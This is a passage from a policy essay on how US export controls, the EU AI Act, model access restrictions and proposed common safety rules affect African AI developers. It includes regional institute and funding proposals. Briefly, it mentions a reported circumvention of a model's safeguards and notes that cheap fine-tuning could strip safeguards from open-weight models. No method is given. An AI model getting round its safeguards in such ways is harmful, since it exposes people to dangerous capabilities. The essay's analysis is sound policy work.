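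The restricted African countries together have well over 200 million people. A university in Kinshasa that wanted eight H100s to train a Lingala model would probably be unable to buy them. This is the clearest case of an American rule that stops Africans from building AI now, and the rule applies regardless of how dangerous the model would be. The university could still rent chips in Cape Town, since it would need far fewer than 750. It might have trouble at a small data centre because, according to Katten, an existing rule requires a licence when a company from a restricted country uses more than half the centre's capacity.

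In the rest of Africa the new rule mostly affects the owners of data centres. An owner in Nairobi who wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company could get the chips only if the supplier had a licence. Suppliers will also want to know who owns the data centre's customers. Many African data centres are short of customers, so losing a large Chinese one could hurt their business. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that direct shipments of advanced chips to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever buys them. Egypt, where Cassava plans to install chips, was in this group under the 2023 controls.

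The next table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to complete two training jobs, assuming as before that each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Threshold | Size in H100s | To adapt AfriqueQwen 14B | To train GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for remote access, 2026 rule | about 750 | 2 hours | about 2 years |
| Small orders outside the cap, 2025 rule | about 1,700 | under 1 hour | 11 months |
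| Country cap, 2025 rule | nearly 50,000 | 2 minutes | 12 days |

A company in Harare could therefore adapt models as much as it liked on rented chips, but would need a licensed supplier to train a model like GPT-4 in a reasonable time. The computing alone would cost $42 million, so lack of money would probably stop the company before the licensing requirement did.

### The European Union's AI Act

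The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce results that people use there. For general-purpose models, its strictest duties normally start once training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. The adaptation of AfriqueQwen 14B took about 2 × 10²¹, more than 4,000 times less. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a team that adapts someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did. All the African adaptations discussed so far used far less than that.

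The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, are a greater threat to African companies, and they apply however little computing a system needs. iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026), which summarises a report by a Nairobi policy organisation and the French development agency, estimates that compliance would initially cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, and over €400,000 once annual maintenance is included. Even the lower figure is more than the five engineers in the earlier estimate would earn in a year. A small Lagos company might have to give up selling its credit-scoring software to a bank in Lisbon.

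That company doesn't have to pay yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. A company that sells only in Nigeria won't have to pay even after those dates.

The EU's AI Act may affect more Africans through imitation than directly. Chatham House expects that nobody will force African states to adopt European rules, but that some may adopt them to keep access to European markets. Kenya's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 sorts systems by risk in much the way the EU does, and would create an AI commissioner. If Kenya also copied the EU's paperwork requirements, a Nairobi start-up with no European customers could face the same kinds of compliance costs as a company in Europe. But Kenya's parliament would have imposed those costs, and it could choose cheaper requirements.

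### Open weights, restricted access and a slower frontier

The diffusion rule also controlled exports of model weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited this to certain closed models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model reached the threshold. The November 2026 rule removed this control too, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The EU's Act gives open models lighter duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Neither the Act nor these American controls stop a developer in Accra from downloading an open-weight model today.

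A future limit on releasing open models could still seriously harm African developers and testers, because both rely on them. The extent of the harm would depend largely on what triggered the limit. A ban on releasing models that had shown a dangerous level of skill with pathogens would not affect the small models that African teams usually adapt, at least until small models reached the same level. A ban based on size alone could block harmless large models while allowing dangerous small ones.

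Access to some of the strongest commercial models has already become less certain. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign staff. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The order came without notice or any means of appeal, and the government lifted it on 1 July.

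African institutions probably lost little in those 19 days. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5. A similar order covering every Claude model would be much worse for Rwanda, whose government developers are building public services on Claude. Such an order would come from Washington, so no African safety institute could prevent it.

Companies restrict access too. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. A ministry with two IT staff probably gains more from keeping such a tool away from criminals than from having a copy. But the protection is temporary, since other models may soon catch up, and organisations with early access can use the delay to repair their systems. Segun and colleagues note that Africa has computer incident response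 teams, which would be natural candidates for early access. If companies leave them out, African banks and ministries may be among the last to fix the security flaws that these models find.

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

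These proposals would not restrict a team in Abuja that adapts existing models. Slower frontier development would give African regulators more time to prepare, but Hausa-speaking patients might also wait longer for a model that understands them. The risk for future African developers is that the leading companies agree on a pace among themselves and then treat newcomers as a threat to the agreement. For now, African institutions can use the promise to admit outside evaluators to ask for places on those teams.

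### Protection for countries that cannot test

A health ministry in Malawi can't inspect the inner workings of an AI model it imports. Common rules let buyers like this benefit from checks that others have made. Orembo reports that António Guterres argued at the Geneva Dialogue that when countries align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology. If a Californian law forces a company to fix a model that helps people make weapons, Malawians are safer too, without paying for the work.

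Countries that import technology can do badly without a common rule. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. The Atlantic Council describes how some American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad while others left foreign markets. An AI company could similarly offer its best safeguards only where a regulator demands them. To prevent that, a common rule would have to require the same safeguards in every country where the company offers its model.

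Orembo replies that countries haven't yet agreed on what safety is, and that coordinating around an incomplete definition could spread its omissions. A model might earn an international certificate and still give dangerous advice in Chichewa. She is right that a certificate wouldn't be enough, and the evidence on African languages supports her. But this is a reason to add Chichewa to the common tests. Scrapping them would leave the ministry in Malawi with the same language problem and less information about everything else the tests measure.

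### Costs, courts and records

Opponents of common rules say that the fixed costs of compliance protect the companies already in the lead. If a safety assessment costs $400,000, that is 40% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $1 million and 0.002% for one with $20 billion. The larger company may also have helped to write the standard, and if so, it probably met most of the requirements before the rule took effect.

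One reply is to let small developers rely on tests others have already done, and to require new tests only for what their own changes could affect. Having no rules can also help leading companies, because a hospital that cannot judge safety will tend to buy from a company it has heard of. A cheap, trusted test would let a start-up show that its product was better.

Another objection is that safety rules depend on working courts, regulators and records, which a country may lack. Zimbabwe launched an AI strategy in 2026, but iAfrica reports that none of the bodies the strategy proposes is operating yet. A state strong enough to enforce rules may also abuse them. Tombe and Kilungu write that Kenya's government ordered an internet shutdown in response to the 2024 tax protests, and that the national human rights commission has since recorded 82 detentions. At least 29 people were still missing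 in early 2025. During the protests, a chatbot explained the tax bill to protesters. If the government had been able to license chatbots, it could have refused that one a licence.

This objection is very strong against rules that rely on the importing country to license, audit and monitor AI, but much weaker against rules for the developer. A company in San Francisco can build a safeguard into a model before selling it abroad, and a Californian regulator can punish the company if it doesn't. The importing country could then concentrate on a few simple rights, such as the right to a human review when a machine stops somebody's welfare payment. But a Californian regulator has little reason to care about patients in Malawi, so the law in the developer's home country would need to let foreign victims complain and claim compensation.

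### Proposals for having both

Several proposals would combine common rules with more African capability. They differ most in who would pay and who would provide access to models, but these details are often missing.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would give access to models | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point plan (Segun and colleagues) | Companies and non-profits, none named | Nobody named | Researchers have begun the language tests |
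| Working group, then task force (Brookings) | No budget given | Nobody named | Proposed in May 2025 |
| Regional institute through the African Union (Orembo) | "The region", no funder named | Nobody named | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Joint procurement | Governments that buy the systems | Suppliers, as a condition of sale | Suggested as a task for an African Union forum |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Developers, once instead of in every country | The developer, to whoever tests first | Shared guidance on test methods |
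| Duties that differ by capability | Richer states and leading companies | Developers of the most capable models | UN calls for help, with no mechanism behind them |

Segun and colleagues propose a human rights approach to AI policy, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. The language tests are the most advanced part of the plan, since the four benchmarks published in 2026 already cover 15 languages between them, counting Twi as a form of Akan. Producing those benchmarks didn't require a continental institute.

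The early warning system is riskier. It would monitor social media, messaging services and radio in real time for deepfakes and incitement. Peace workers in Ethiopia could use it to answer a false rumour before anyone acted on it, but a security service could also use it to find critics. Segun and colleagues want journalists, communities and the authorities to benefit from the warnings, but don't specify who would control the system. It would be safer if independent researchers ran it and had access only to public posts and broadcasts.

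The institute in the plan would test African models, study risks and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Orembo's version would work through the African Union and include civil society groups, because they often notice harms before they are officially recorded. For a quicker start, Brookings proposed that the Africa AI Council immediately convene a temporary group of existing experts, who would also represent the region abroad. A permanent task force would follow and check that systems in use met its safety standards. Brookings argued that this would be faster than waiting for each government, since national plans can take two years or more.

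The council's speed is an advantage, but it may be a poor host for safety work because its main purpose is to build an AI industry. The African Union has a broader mandate but moves more slowly. Orembo's July 2026 list of encouraging first steps did not include a regional task force.

The nearest thing to a new institute is the AI safety and standards centre that AICE Africa and Eswatini's standards authority launched on 27 October 2026, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The centre will train auditors and regulators, and it plans a summit in July 2027. The international standards it intends to use deal with how an organisation manages AI and its risks, so a hospital could meet them while its chatbot still gave bad advice in siSwati. The centre will need its testing laboratory to find that kind of failure, but the laboratory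 is still only a proposal.

A regional institute would not be very expensive. If it employed 30 researchers at $50,000 each and spent another $2.5 million a year on fieldwork, computing and administration, it would cost $4 million a year. allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes a plan to raise up to $10 billion for African AI by 2035, with "trust" as one of its five areas. One per cent of $10 billion would fund the institute for 25 years. However, in February 2026 the bank was only about to begin a ten-month search for partners.

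Other funding plans are no further along. The report summarised by iAfrica calls for a $200 million fund for AI governance over five years, which would be ample. East African governments have declared that they will set up a regional AI fund, but it is meant to turn local inventions into commercial products. So far, the plans backed by governments or development banks are mostly about growth, which is consistent with African leaders' speeches.

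Access to unreleased models is a harder problem, because an institute can't simply buy it and Kenya's seat in the testing network doesn't guarantee it. Joint procurement might help. Segun and colleagues want their forum to negotiate collectively with technology companies for fair terms and better safeguards. The African Union's vaccine trust set a partial precedent in 2021, when it arranged to buy up to 400 million doses of a Covid vaccine for the union's member states. A group of health ministries could refuse to buy an AI medical assistant unless the company supplied test results in their patients' languages and let a regional institute test each new version before clinics received it.

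Medical chatbots alone would give the ministries little bargaining power. At the price quoted earlier, 1,000 clinics would spend about $90,000 a year on commercial tokens. If all 54 countries bought the same amount, the total would be less than $5 million, and a company with billions in revenue could lose the sale with little effect. The ministries would do better to negotiate alongside the departments that buy cloud storage and office software, on which governments spend far more.

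Mutual recognition would save African developers money, as well as governments. If a start-up had to spend €193,000 on compliance in each of five countries, it would pay nearly €1 million. With mutual recognition, it could pass one test in Kigali and use the result in Nairobi. The testing network's 2026 guidance makes this easier, because regulators are more likely to trust a result if they know how the testers got it. But recognition has to work in both directions. If Kenya accepted every British test and Britain accepted none of Kenya's, developers would have little reason to use Kenyan testers.

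Automatic recognition should also apply only to results that depend little on the setting, such as tests of a model's abilities. To judge whether nurses use a model safely, Kenya might do better to rely on results from a rural clinic in Uganda than on a British test.

The idea of duties that differ by capability comes from environmental law. The 1992 climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", with richer ones expected to take the lead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better model for AI. It required developing countries to give up the same chemicals as everyone else but allowed them about ten extra years, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them.

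An AI agreement could split its duties in a similar way. Extra time would make sense for audits, record-keeping and training inspectors, but not for a ban on releasing a model that helps people make pathogens. A single release could be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas no single factory could destroy the ozone layer. The strictest duties should therefore depend on what a model can do, wherever its developer is based.

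Regulators can use computing power to decide which models to examine first, but it can't be the only trigger for a review. The adaptation of N-ATLaS would have taken about 13 GPU hours, and someone could use a similar amount to weaken the safeguards of a dangerous open-weight model. A rule that counted only the computing used for the change would miss the altered model. Measuring a model's abilities takes more work than counting chips, which is another reason African regulators would need help from a fund.

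No such fund exists yet. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members called for affordable computing power, open models and training for developing countries, but Tombe and Kilungu write that the UN has not built any mechanism to provide them. Until one exists, an agreement of this kind would give an African regulator a later deadline but not the staff or equipment to meet it.
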